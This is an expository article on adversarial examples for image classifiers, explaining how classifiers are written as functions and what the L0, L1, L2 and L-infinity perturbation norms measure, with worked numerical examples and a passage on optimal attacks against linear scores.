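# Image classifiers as functions from pixels to labels, and what the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms measure

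## How an image classifier is written as a function

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary photographs. But Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that altering an image so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice could make a network give it a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

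To study altered images, researchers need to write the classifier as a mathematical function and measure how large an alteration is. For both, they treat an image as a list of numbers. They mostly measure size with one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the altered values, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the alteration, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

### From a picture to a point

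A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers for the strength of its red, green and blue light. In the usual 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 to 255. An image of height H and width W with C colour channels is therefore an element of {0, …, 255}^(H×W×C), the set of all ways to fill H × W × C places with such numbers.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small labelled photographs that researchers often use for testing. Each image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide with three colour channels, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file in which every image takes up 3,073 bytes. The first byte is the label, a number from 0 to 9, and the rest are 1,024 red values, 1,024 green and 1,024 blue, each set stored row by row. *CIFAR10 small images classification dataset*, a documentation page for the Keras software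 library, gives the training images as an array of shape (50000, 32, 32, 3), with the three colour values of each pixel side by side. The order doesn't affect the norms as long as it is the same for every image.

There are 256^3072 possible images of this format, or about 10^7398. Almost all of them look like static. A classifier trained on 50,000 images has to assign a label to every possible image.

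The usual first step is to divide each value by 255, so that black becomes 0 and full intensity becomes 1. The image is then a list of n = 3,072 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, or equivalently a point in the n-dimensional box [0,1]^n. *PPD* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2018) keeps the pixels in a grid and writes the space as [0,1]^(H×W×C), while *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) flattens the grid into a vector of 3hw numbers. Both notations describe the same object. The scale matters when reading numbers from a paper, because a change from black to full intensity has size 1 after scaling and 255 before.

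### Scores, labels and regions

The simplest classifier computes one score per class by multiplying each coordinate by a weight, adding the products and then adding a constant. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, work through an example with three classes and an image of four pixels, whose unscaled values are 56, 231, 24 and 2.

| Class | Weights for the four pixels | Constant | Score |
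|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

(The slide prints 61.95 for the ship, which leaves out the constant.) Dog has the highest score, so the classifier returns "dog".

For a CIFAR-10 image the same recipe takes in 3,072 numbers and puts out ten scores. A neural network does this in several stages. Each layer multiplies by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, and the next layer works on the result. Researchers call the final scores logits. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, which many later papers use, Z(x) is the list of logits for an image x, and a function called softmax turns it into positive numbers that add up to 1:

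F(x)_i = exp(Z(x)_i) / (exp(Z(x)_1) + … + exp(Z(x)_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People usually read these as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The label is C(x) = argmax_i F(x)_i, the class i with the largest value. Softmax preserves order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Carlini and Wagner write C*(x) for the correct label.

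For many purposes only the start and the end of this chain matter. Szegedy and colleagues describe f as "a classifier mapping image pixel value vectors to a discrete label set". With K labels and images in the box, that is

f: [0,1]^n → {1, …, K}

The classifier divides the box into K regions, one for each label. Each region contains all the images that get its label, so every image in the box is in exactly one region. The regions meet at the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal.

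In the toy example, the dog score minus the cat score is 1.3x₁ + 1.8x₂ + 2.0x₃ − 2.0x₄ + 2.1, where x₁ to x₄ are the pixel values. The boundary between the two classes is the flat surface where this difference equals zero. The dog score minus the ship score is 1.5x₁ + 1.05x₂ + 1.9x₃ + 0.3x₄ + 4.4. Pixel values are never negative, so this difference is always positive, and the classifier never labels a valid image "ship". In a real network the boundaries bend, and a single label's region may consist of many separate pieces.

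The label is constant inside a region and changes abruptly at the boundary. An attacker who could observe only f could not tell from a small step in any direction whether the boundary had come closer. The logits change smoothly enough for an attacker to tell, which is why most attacks use the logits or a quantity computed from them.

### Perturbations and the two standard problems

A perturbation is an array δ of the same shape as the image x, and adding it gives the new image x + δ. The entries of δ may be negative, but x + δ has to stay in [0,1]^n, since a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than full intensity.

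In the toy classifier, this constraint prevents an attacker from changing the label by brightening the fourth pixel alone. Dog leads cat by 534.7 points, and each unit of extra brightness in that pixel cuts the lead by 2. The attacker would have to raise the pixel from 2 to 270, but the scale stops at 255. Raising it to 255 and also setting the third pixel to 0 cuts the lead by 506 + 48 = 554, which changes the label to "cat".

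An attack is targeted if it aims at one chosen wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Against this classifier, an untargeted attack can succeed, and so can a targeted attack aimed at "cat", but one aimed at "ship" has no solution. When every target is reachable, the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the K − 1 targeted ones. Results for targeted attacks therefore depend on how the experimenter picks the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label and the hardest. They warn that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack aimed at the easiest wrong label needs no change on the remaining 20% of images.

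The literature poses the attacker's task in two ways. Write size(δ) for whichever measure is in use. The first problem asks for the smallest perturbation that does the job:

minimise size(δ), subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n

Here t is the target label; for an untargeted attack the condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version, using the L2 norm to measure the size of δ. The solution is the closest image to x that has the label t, and there may be more than one. They noted that finding it exactly is hard in general, so they used an approximation that balances the size of the change against the network's loss, which is low when the network gives t a high score.

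Carlini and Wagner made the problem easier to solve with two substitutions. They replaced the condition on the label with a smoother one on the logits, for instance that no other class's logit exceeds the target's. They also removed the box constraint by writing each new coordinate as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any wᵢ. Ordinary gradient methods can then search over w without constraints.

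The second problem fixes a budget ε in advance and asks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n

Here y is the correct label, and the loss is high when the network gives y a low score. The set of images within the budget is the norm ball around x. This version suits people who train and test defences because they can build it into a training procedure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses the network's weights to keep errors low, and the other then chooses the perturbation that raises them most.

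The two problems carry nearly the same information. If the smallest untargeted perturbation for an image has size ρ, then an attack with budget ε can succeed on that image exactly when ε is at least ρ. Knowing ρ for every test image would therefore determine which images can be attacked at any budget. In practice nobody knows ρ. A successful attack shows only that ρ is no larger than the perturbation it found, and a failed attack shows nothing about ρ without a proof that no perturbation within the budget works.

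Researchers also use attacks built for fixed budgets to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, gave such an attack very small steps and an L2 budget of 1,000 when training their robust models, and stopped it as soon as the label changed. Their largest images have 480,000 coordinates, so no two of them can be further apart than √480,000, or about 693. The budget therefore never limits the attack, and the size of the perturbation when it stops serves as the estimate.

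### Three meanings of "wrong label"

So far we have used "wrong" without defining it. An attack leaves two images, each with a true label, and the new prediction could be compared with several things. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature into three groups. Below, c is the true label, x is the original image and x′ is the perturbed one.

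- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer is different from before.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original image.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the true label of the new image.

A classifier's output can differ from the correct label even when the image is a single grey pixel. Suppose the pixel's value runs from 0 to 1, and the correct label is "dark" below 0.5 and "light" from 0.5 up. If the classifier has learned a threshold of 0.6 instead, it labels pixels between 0.5 and 0.6 "dark" when the correct label is "light".

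| Move | Prediction | Truth | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 → 0.55 | dark → dark | dark → light | no | no | yes |
| 0.58 → 0.62 | dark → light | light → light | yes | no | no |
| 0.45 → 0.65 | dark → light | dark → light | yes | yes | no |

The second move corrects a mistake, but it still counts as a successful attack under the prediction-change definition. In the third, the classifier correctly follows a real change in the pixel, yet this counts as a successful attack under two of the three definitions. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, whatever the budget, but under the other two it has one wherever the budget is large enough to cross a true border between classes.

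Changing a classifier's prediction can take far more changes to the input than causing an error. Diochnos and colleagues show this for strings of random bits, which can be seen as black-and-white images, and for rules that output "yes" only when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the classifier has learned a list of 100. By their formulas, an attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's prediction, which makes it sound robust. But six flips are always enough to produce an error. The attacker switches on the five bits that the true rule requires and, if the classifier also outputs "yes", switches off a bit that only the classifier requires. On these grounds, they recommend the error-region definition for general use.

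The three definitions usually agree for images. Suppose the classifier is right about the original, so f(x) = c(x), and the true label is the same everywhere in the norm ball, so c(x′) = c(x). Then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are equal, so all three definitions compare f(x′) with the same label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accept both conditions as approximately true for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, and conclude that the definitions are nearly equivalent in practice. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) nevertheless defines a separate minimum distance for each, which seems safer. Experimenters can check the first condition against a labelled test set, but only human observers can test the second, because it concerns what people would call every image in the ball.

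The second condition is certain to fail if the budget is large enough. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is wrong for every image from another class. On a test set with ten equally common classes, no classifier could keep the original label for more than 10% of the images, so this failure would not count as a flaw in the classifier.

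Most experiments use the corrupted-instance definition because it needs only the label that came with the test image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the images that the classifier gets right, then multiply the accuracy on clean images by the fraction of attacks that fail. If clean accuracy is 90% and the attack succeeds on half of the correctly classified images, accuracy under attack is 45%. One of their three datasets requires no human judge, because its labels record which of ten image generators produced each picture, and a small edit does not change that.

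*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) uses the common description of an adversarial example as an input whose prediction flips from correct to incorrect. It raises the question of why x′, rather than x, should be called adversarial when the two are close together and have different labels. Each is a small perturbation of the other, so the change in prediction alone doesn't determine which one is adversarial. Identifying the incorrect prediction requires a true label.

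### Whole numbers and rounding

The box [0,1]^n contains points that an ordinary image file cannot store. Neighbouring 8-bit values lie 1/255 apart, or about 0.004, and an attack that searches the continuous box will nearly always end up between them. Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem first and then rounded each coordinate to the nearest whole level, which made the adversarial example slightly worse. When rounding made the attack fail, they searched nearby integer images by changing one value at a time, and this always restored the attack. They explain that earlier work could mostly ignore rounding because a perturbation of 0.1 per coordinate is about 25 levels, so a change of half a level rarely affects whether the attack succeeds. Their own perturbations were small enough that rounding did matter.

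*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the common PNG and JPEG formats hold 8-bit integers. Saving an adversarial image therefore rounds its pixel values, which can restore the correct label, and some papers do not mention whether they rounded before measuring. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes a deployed classifier as two functions: a normaliser, which converts integers to real numbers, and a network that works on the real numbers. An attacker who finds a real-valued solution must convert it to integers. When the normaliser converts these back to real numbers, the result is slightly different from the original solution and may be in a different decision region.

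Values can also be rounded to levels other than the nearest. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient of the loss to choose whether to round each value up or down, so that the rounding helps the attack. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as a separate optimisation problem. Even if each coordinate can move only to the level just above or just below, a 32 × 32 colour image has 2^3072 possible roundings, or around 10^925.

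Rounding pixel values can defend a classifier against small perturbations. If the clean image lies on the grid of allowed pixel values, rounding removes any L-infinity perturbation smaller than half a step, a result that *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) states and uses. With pure black-and-white inputs the step is 1, so the guarantee covers perturbations smaller than 0.5, and in the paper's experiments the rounded models kept exactly their clean accuracy at budgets up to 0.3. With 8-bit images half a step is only about 0.002. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a change of one full step that rounding does not remove.

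Coarser grids of pixel values give only limited protection against attacks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces photographs to a few brightness levels with a method that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. With 20 levels, the attacked images in its worked examples drew almost the same confidence in the wrong class as they did without any defence. Using 6 levels partly disrupted the attack, but the wrong class still ranked first in several cases. This is partly because some pixel values in a 256-level photograph lie close to the midpoint between two coarse levels, where a tiny change can alter which way they round.

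### Resizing and normalising

Networks usually accept images of only one size. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 pixels, and CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, takes 224 × 224 in the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used. Their images were up to 400 × 400 pixels, so they resized each one and then normalised it by subtracting a fixed mean from its values and dividing by a fixed standard deviation.

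If the attacker alters the 400 × 400 image, then f must take that image as its input and include both the resizing and the normalization. Leaving these steps out changes the measured sizes. For example, dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 turns a change of 0.01 into one of 0.04. Resizing reduces the original's 480,000 coordinates to 150,528, and the interpolation used is a linear operation, so there are at least 329,472 independent directions in which the attacker can alter the original, within the limits of the box, without changing what reaches the network. Any norm on the original image still includes the full size of those changes.

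Defences often add steps such as JPEG compression or noise removal. The defence that Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues propose shuffles the pixels in a secret order and passes on only part of the image's Fourier transform. However elaborate the added steps are, f still maps the array that the attacker can alter to the output label, and one measures the perturbation on that array.

### A closed list of labels

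Seoul National University's introductory course note *Note 02* gives the usual description of image classification, which is assigning an image one label from a fixed set of categories. Every input therefore gets a label, even if no sensible one exists. For example, the softmax values still add up to 1 when the input is random static. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Such inputs arguably have no well-defined true label c, but f still assigns them one of its labels. Unlike a person, f cannot answer "I do not know" unless its designer adds that output.

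The list also has gaps. Krizhevsky notes that the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, that "truck" covers only big trucks, and that neither includes pickup trucks. A CIFAR-10 classifier will still assign a photograph of a pickup to one of its ten classes. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, includes "pickup truck", so the same photograph would have a correct label there.

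Some photographs fit several labels, but the formalism assumes that each image has exactly one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state this assumption and mention the alternative of treating the label as probabilistic. If a picture shows a dog on a ship, an attack that changes the prediction from "dog" to "ship" counts as a success even though both labels are correct. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how fine the labels are. CIFAR-100 gives every image a fine label, such as "oak" or "maple", and a coarse one, such as "trees". A perturbation that changes the prediction from "oak" to "maple" creates an adversarial example under the fine labels but causes no error under the coarse ones. Merging classes removes boundaries between them, so for the same underlying network the smallest successful perturbation can only stay the same or grow.

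Some newer classifiers do not have a fixed list of labels. With CLIP, the user types in a set of descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog"; the model computes how well the image matches each, and the best match becomes the label. K and the function f are therefore undefined until someone writes the list. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this by attaching a small trained network with a set number of outputs to CLIP's image encoder.) Adding a description can shrink the existing regions but never enlarge them. An image that keeps its label may end up closer to a boundary, so the smallest perturbation measured with ten descriptions may no longer be the smallest with eleven.

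## What the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms count

Both versions of the attacker's task need a number for size(δ). Researchers usually take it from a family of formulas called the Lp norms. To compute one, raise the absolute value of every coordinate of δ to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p)

Suppose a greyscale image has only two pixels, and an attacker changes them by 0.3 and 0.4. With p = 2 the formula gives the L2 norm, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. As p grows, the larger change dominates the sum. At p = 10 the result is 0.402, and in the limit it is the L-infinity norm, 0.4, which is the larger of the two changes.

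L0 comes from letting p shrink towards 0. The p-th root is undefined at p = 0, so we leave it out and keep only the sum. Each non-zero term then tends to 1, so the sum tends to the number of changed coordinates, which is 2 here.

According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy and colleagues used L2, and later Papernot and colleagues argued for L0 and Goodfellow and colleagues argued for L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner did not favor any of the three norms and built an attack for each.

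L0 is not strictly a norm, because multiplying a vector by a number must multiply its norm by the absolute value of that number. Doubling the changes above to 0.6 and 0.8 doubles L2 from 0.5 to 1, but L0 stays at 2 because the same two coordinates have changed. An attacker can lower L0 only by returning a changed coordinate to its exact original value, so a gradient method has no slope to follow. *σ-zero* (2024) solves this by replacing the count with the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) over all coordinates, where σ is a small positive constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 to the sum and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09.

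The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.7 in the two-pixel example. One change of 0.5 has the same L1 size as fifty changes of 0.01. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) expresses an L1 budget as an average per coordinate and multiplies by 3HW to get the total. An average of 1/255 allows a total of 12.0 on a 32 × 32 colour image and 590 on a 224 × 224 one. The paper's attacker must also stay within a cap on the change at each coordinate.

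### The shape of each ball

With only two or three coordinates, one can draw the norm ball.

| Measure | Two coordinates | Three coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Square | Cube |
| L2 | Disc | Solid sphere |
| L1 | Square standing on a corner | Octahedron |
| L0, one change allowed | Two crossing lines | Three crossing lines |
| L0, two changes allowed | The whole plane | Three crossing planes |

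For the same radius, the L1 ball fits inside the L2 ball, which fits inside the L-infinity ball. All three reach equally far along the axes, where only one coordinate changes, but they reach different distances along diagonals. In three dimensions the L-infinity ball is a cube, and its corners are √3 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. In n dimensions the factor is √n, which is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image.

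The lines and planes of an L0 ball extend to the edge of the box of valid images, because L0 puts no limit on how much a changed coordinate may change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the general case. If the attacker may change t of k pixels, the ball consists of one flat piece for every choice of t pixels, and each piece has t × C dimensions, where C is the number of colour channels. For five pixels of a 32 × 32 colour image, this gives about 9.3 trillion pieces of 15 dimensions each. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) treats each piece as an L-infinity neighbourhood in which only the chosen pixels can vary.

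L1, L2 and L-infinity balls are convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in the ball stays inside it. L0 balls are generally not convex. Suppose one image differs from x only in pixel A, and another only in pixel B. Both satisfy a budget of one pixel, but their average differs from x in both pixels and so exceeds the budget.

Many methods for proving robustness work only on convex sets, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the smallest convex set that contains an L0 ball of radius t. For a greyscale image at the centre of a box that extends 1 in every direction, this set is the part of the L1 ball of radius t that lies inside the box. For other images, they rescale each change by the distance to the edge of the box in that direction. In a colour image, each pixel contributes the largest rescaled change among its channels.

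With three coordinates and t = 2, this convex set fills five-sixths of the box. With 20 coordinates and the same t, their formula gives less than one part in two trillion. A proof that covers an L0 ball by covering the whole box would therefore have to deal almost entirely with images the attacker can't produce.

### Two changes to the same image

One way to alter a 32 × 32 colour image is to change every coordinate by 8/255. Another is to turn a single black pixel white.

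| Alteration | L0 (pixels) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate changes by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.739 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 3 | 1.732 | 1 |

The two alterations differ in L2 size by less than half a percent. In L0, which counts changed pixels, changing every pixel is the largest alteration possible and changing one pixel is the smallest. In L-infinity, the white pixel is the larger alteration by a factor of about 32, and no alteration could be larger.

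An L2 budget of 1.74 therefore allows both alterations. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows only the one spread over the whole image, and an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the white pixel.

### How the norms limit each other

L2 and L-infinity can't vary independently. Let m be the number of changed coordinates and M the largest change, so that M is the L-infinity norm. The sum of squares includes M², so L2 is at least M. Each of the m non-zero squares is at most M², so the sum is at most m × M². Taking square roots gives

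‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √m × ‖δ‖_∞

L2 equals the lower limit when only one coordinate changes, and the upper limit when all the changed coordinates change by the same amount. Both alterations in the table are at the upper limit, since √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.739 and √3 × 1 = 1.732. (The white pixel counts as three coordinates here.)

Rearranging the inequality shows that m, the number of changed coordinates, is at least (L2 / L-infinity)². If a perturbation has an L2 size of 0.5 and changes no coordinate by more than 8/255, it must change at least 255 coordinates.

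Two attacks in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) have the same L-infinity size but can have very different L2 sizes. Both take one step based on the gradient of the loss, which measures how each coordinate affects the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient up or down by the full ε. The other attack divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry and multiplies by ε, so the coordinate with the steepest gradient moves by ε and the rest usually move less. Before clipping at black and full intensity, both perturbations have an L-infinity size of ε, but the sign method also has the largest L2 size possible within that limit if no gradient entry is zero. The paper reports average L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes over 1,000 images, which is more informative than reporting ε alone.

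Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, point out that the L2 norm doesn't limit how many pixels change or how the change is spread. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every coordinate but doesn't require it, since changing one coordinate by ε gives the same L-infinity size as changing all of them by ε. They therefore overstate the case when they write that L-infinity attacks have to change every pixel and colour channel. Their method starts from a perturbation with a small L2 or L-infinity norm and sets its least useful coordinates back to zero. They report that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this left 47% of the pixels unchanged and reduced the L2 size by 8.1%.

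### Converting budgets

Dividing an L2 size by √n gives the root-mean-square change, which is how much each coordinate would change if all of them changed equally. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or 2.3/255. Multiplying an L-infinity budget by √n gives the largest L2 size it permits.

| Image | n | Largest L2 size under an L-infinity budget of 4/255 | Root-mean-square change at an L2 size of 0.5 |
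|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 784 | 0.44 | 4.55/255 |
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 0.87 | 2.30/255 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 6.09 | 0.33/255 |

The same L2 budget is much tighter on a large image. If an attacker spreads a budget of 0.5 evenly over a 224 × 224 image, each coordinate changes by a third of a brightness level, which would disappear in rounding. In an 8-bit file, every changed coordinate has to move by at least 1/255, so the attacker can change at most 16,256 coordinates, or 11% of the image.

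Equal numbers in different norms don't describe equal budgets either. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey (see the previous section), but an L2 budget of 0.5 is too small to turn one black pixel mid-grey, because changing its three coordinates by 0.5 each has an L2 size of 0.87.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose choosing comparable budgets by setting ε_p = ε_∞ × n^(1/p), which multiplies the L-infinity budget by √n for L2 and by n for L1. The rule, which has no version for L0, keeps the average ratio between the L2 size of the image and that of the perturbation the same across norms and image sizes. They therefore suggest that it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception, though they don't test this on people.

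*When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a paper on attacking quantum classifiers, uses the L2 version of the rule and gives another reason for it. Random noise with standard deviation κ in each of n coordinates has an L2 size of about κ√n, so a detector that measured only L2 could not distinguish a perturbation of that size from ordinary noise.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also multiplies the L-infinity budget by √n to set the L2 budget, aiming for a fair comparison between the two attacks. But this makes the L2 ball just large enough to reach the corners of the L-infinity ball, so it contains the entire L-infinity ball and many other perturbations. For CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the matching L2 budget is 1.739, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. An ideal L2 attacker could make every change available to the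 L-infinity attacker, and others too. If a classifier makes more errors under L2 at matched budgets, this may be because the L2 attacker has more options.

### How many images a ball holds

Image files store whole numbers, so we can count the images in a ball exactly. If an attacker may change one pixel of a 32 × 32 colour image, they can choose any of 1,024 pixels and give it any of 256³ − 1 new colours. Including the original, the ball contains 17,179,868,161 images.

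Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each coordinate can stay where it is or move up or down by up to eight levels, so it has 17 possible values. If no coordinate is within eight levels of 0 or 255, the ball contains 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. If the image is completely black, each coordinate can only stay or go up, so the ball contains 9^3072 images, or about 10^2931.

A computer that classified a million images per second could check all 17 billion one-pixel changes in under five hours and determine whether any of them alters the label. Changing two pixels gives about 1.5 × 10^20 images, which would take the same computer nearly five million years. The L-infinity ball contains too many images to check them all.

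The L-infinity ball contains vastly more images than the set of one-pixel changes, but it excludes most of those changes. When pixel values are not near 0 or 255, only about 5 million of the 17 billion one-pixel changes stay within 8/255. A classifier could therefore keep its label on every image in the L-infinity ball and still fail when one pixel changes.

### Pixels or coordinates

For colour images, an L0 norm can count pixels or coordinates. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours has changed, because they don't consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour plane but not another. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an earlier L0 method by Papernot and colleagues, counts each colour channel separately. Changing all three colours of one pixel therefore has an L0 size of 3 by that convention and 1 by Carlini and Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner used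 both counts to compare their attack with the earlier one.

Both conventions are still in use. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and *FocusBranch* (2026) count pixels, while *σ-zero* counts coordinates. *Sparse-RS* (2020) covers both and calls them "not directly comparable". Its coordinate version treats the colour image as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels.

Changing one pixel changes at most three coordinates, so a limit on changed pixels implies a limit three times as large on changed coordinates. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because three changed coordinates may belong to three different pixels. On a 32 × 32 image, an attacker who may change any three coordinates can produce about 8 × 10^16 images, compared with 17 billion for one who may change one pixel.

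### Scales and averages

The numbers also depend on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner report all their distances on the scale from 0 to 1. Some programs use a scale from −1 to 1 instead, which doubles every L1, L2 and L-infinity distance. L0 is the same on all these scales.

Standardised inputs are harder to convert because the factor can differ between colours. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, preprocessing commonly subtracts a mean from the red, green and blue values, then divides them by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A budget of 4/255 is 0.0157 on the scale from 0 to 1, and becomes 0.069 for red and 0.070 for green and blue after the division. Applying 4/255 directly to the standardised values would allow less than a quarter of the intended change.

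*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which studies classifiers for images made from financial data, handles this by defining the budget on the raw values and converting both the budget and the limits of the valid range whenever the network takes standardised inputs. With the usual ImageNet mean for red, 0.485, black becomes −2.12 and full intensity becomes 2.25.

Comparing root-mean-square changes can be misleading when images have different numbers of coordinates. Szegedy and colleagues searched for perturbations with a small L2 norm but reported the root-mean-square change, which they called distortion. For one of their networks for MNIST digits, the average distortion was 0.058. These images have 784 pixels, so multiplying by √784 = 28 gives an L2 size of 1.62. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065, about a ninth as much. But if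 AlexNet's inputs have 224 × 224 × 3 coordinates, the L2 size is about 2.5, larger than for the digits.

Papers don't always make clear which quantity they report. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as the "standard Euclidean (root-mean-square) distance", but their formula does not divide by n. A reader who took their L2 distances for root-mean-square values would overstate the change per pixel by a factor of 28 on MNIST.

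### What all the norms ignore

Every norm in this section depends only on the sizes of the changes, not on where they occur or whether they raise or lower a value. Raising every coordinate by 8/255 makes the picture slightly brighter. Raising a random half of the coordinates and lowering the rest by the same amount covers it in faint speckle. The two perturbations have the same L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes.

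L0 also doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are. Forty-five changed pixels have an L0 count of 45 whether they form five solid 3 × 3 squares or are scattered over the whole image. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) uses a variant called the group L0 norm, which counts the smallest number of patches needed to cover the changed pixels. With 3 × 3 patches, the count is 5 for the solid squares and can be as high as 45 for the scattered pixels.

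The norms also don't depend on the original image x or what it depicts. A short stroke of six white pixels could turn a handwritten 1 into something like a 7, while six white pixels along the edge would leave it a 1. If the six pixels were black before, the L2 size of the change is √6, or about 2.45, in both cases. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity", and they leave the search for a better metric to future work.

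A change can also be as large as possible under L0, L2 and L-infinity and still leave the picture looking much the same. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image might show alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. If the stripes shift sideways by one pixel, the image looks much the same, but every pixel has switched between black and white. The L0 count is then 1,024 pixels, L2 is 55.4 and L-infinity is 1, which are the largest values possible for images of this format.

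## What can be proved about perturbations under each norm

A norm measures only the size of a perturbation, but whether the label changes also depends on the classifier and the image. For a linear score, one can compute the worst perturbation of each size exactly. For other classifiers, researchers have proved that adversarial examples must exist under certain assumptions. They have also built certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the label of a given image.

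### The best attack on a linear score

A linear score has the form g·x + b, where g·x is short for g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ. The list g is the gradient of the score, so gᵢ is the amount by which the score rises when coordinate i rises by 1. A perturbation δ changes the score by g·δ. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score as far as possible. (To lower it, reverse every sign.)

- Under an L-infinity budget, each coordinate has its own limit of ε. The attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε, up where gᵢ is positive and down where it is negative. This perturbation is ε·sign(g), and it raises the score by ε times the L1 norm of g.
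- Under an L2 budget, the coordinates share one total. The attacker does best by moving in the direction of g itself, with δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, which raises the score by ε‖g‖₂. A coordinate with twice the gradient gets twice the change.
- Under an L1 budget, the attacker spends everything on the coordinate with the steepest gradient and gains ε times the largest |gᵢ|.
- Under an L0 budget of k coordinates, only the pixel range limits each change. Raising coordinate i to 1 gains gᵢ(1 − xᵢ) if gᵢ is positive, and lowering it to 0 gains |gᵢ|xᵢ if gᵢ is negative. The attacker picks the k coordinates with the largest gains, none of which can exceed |gᵢ|.

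The results for L1, L2 and L-infinity are cases of one rule. If p and q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

the largest value of g·δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε is ε‖g‖_q

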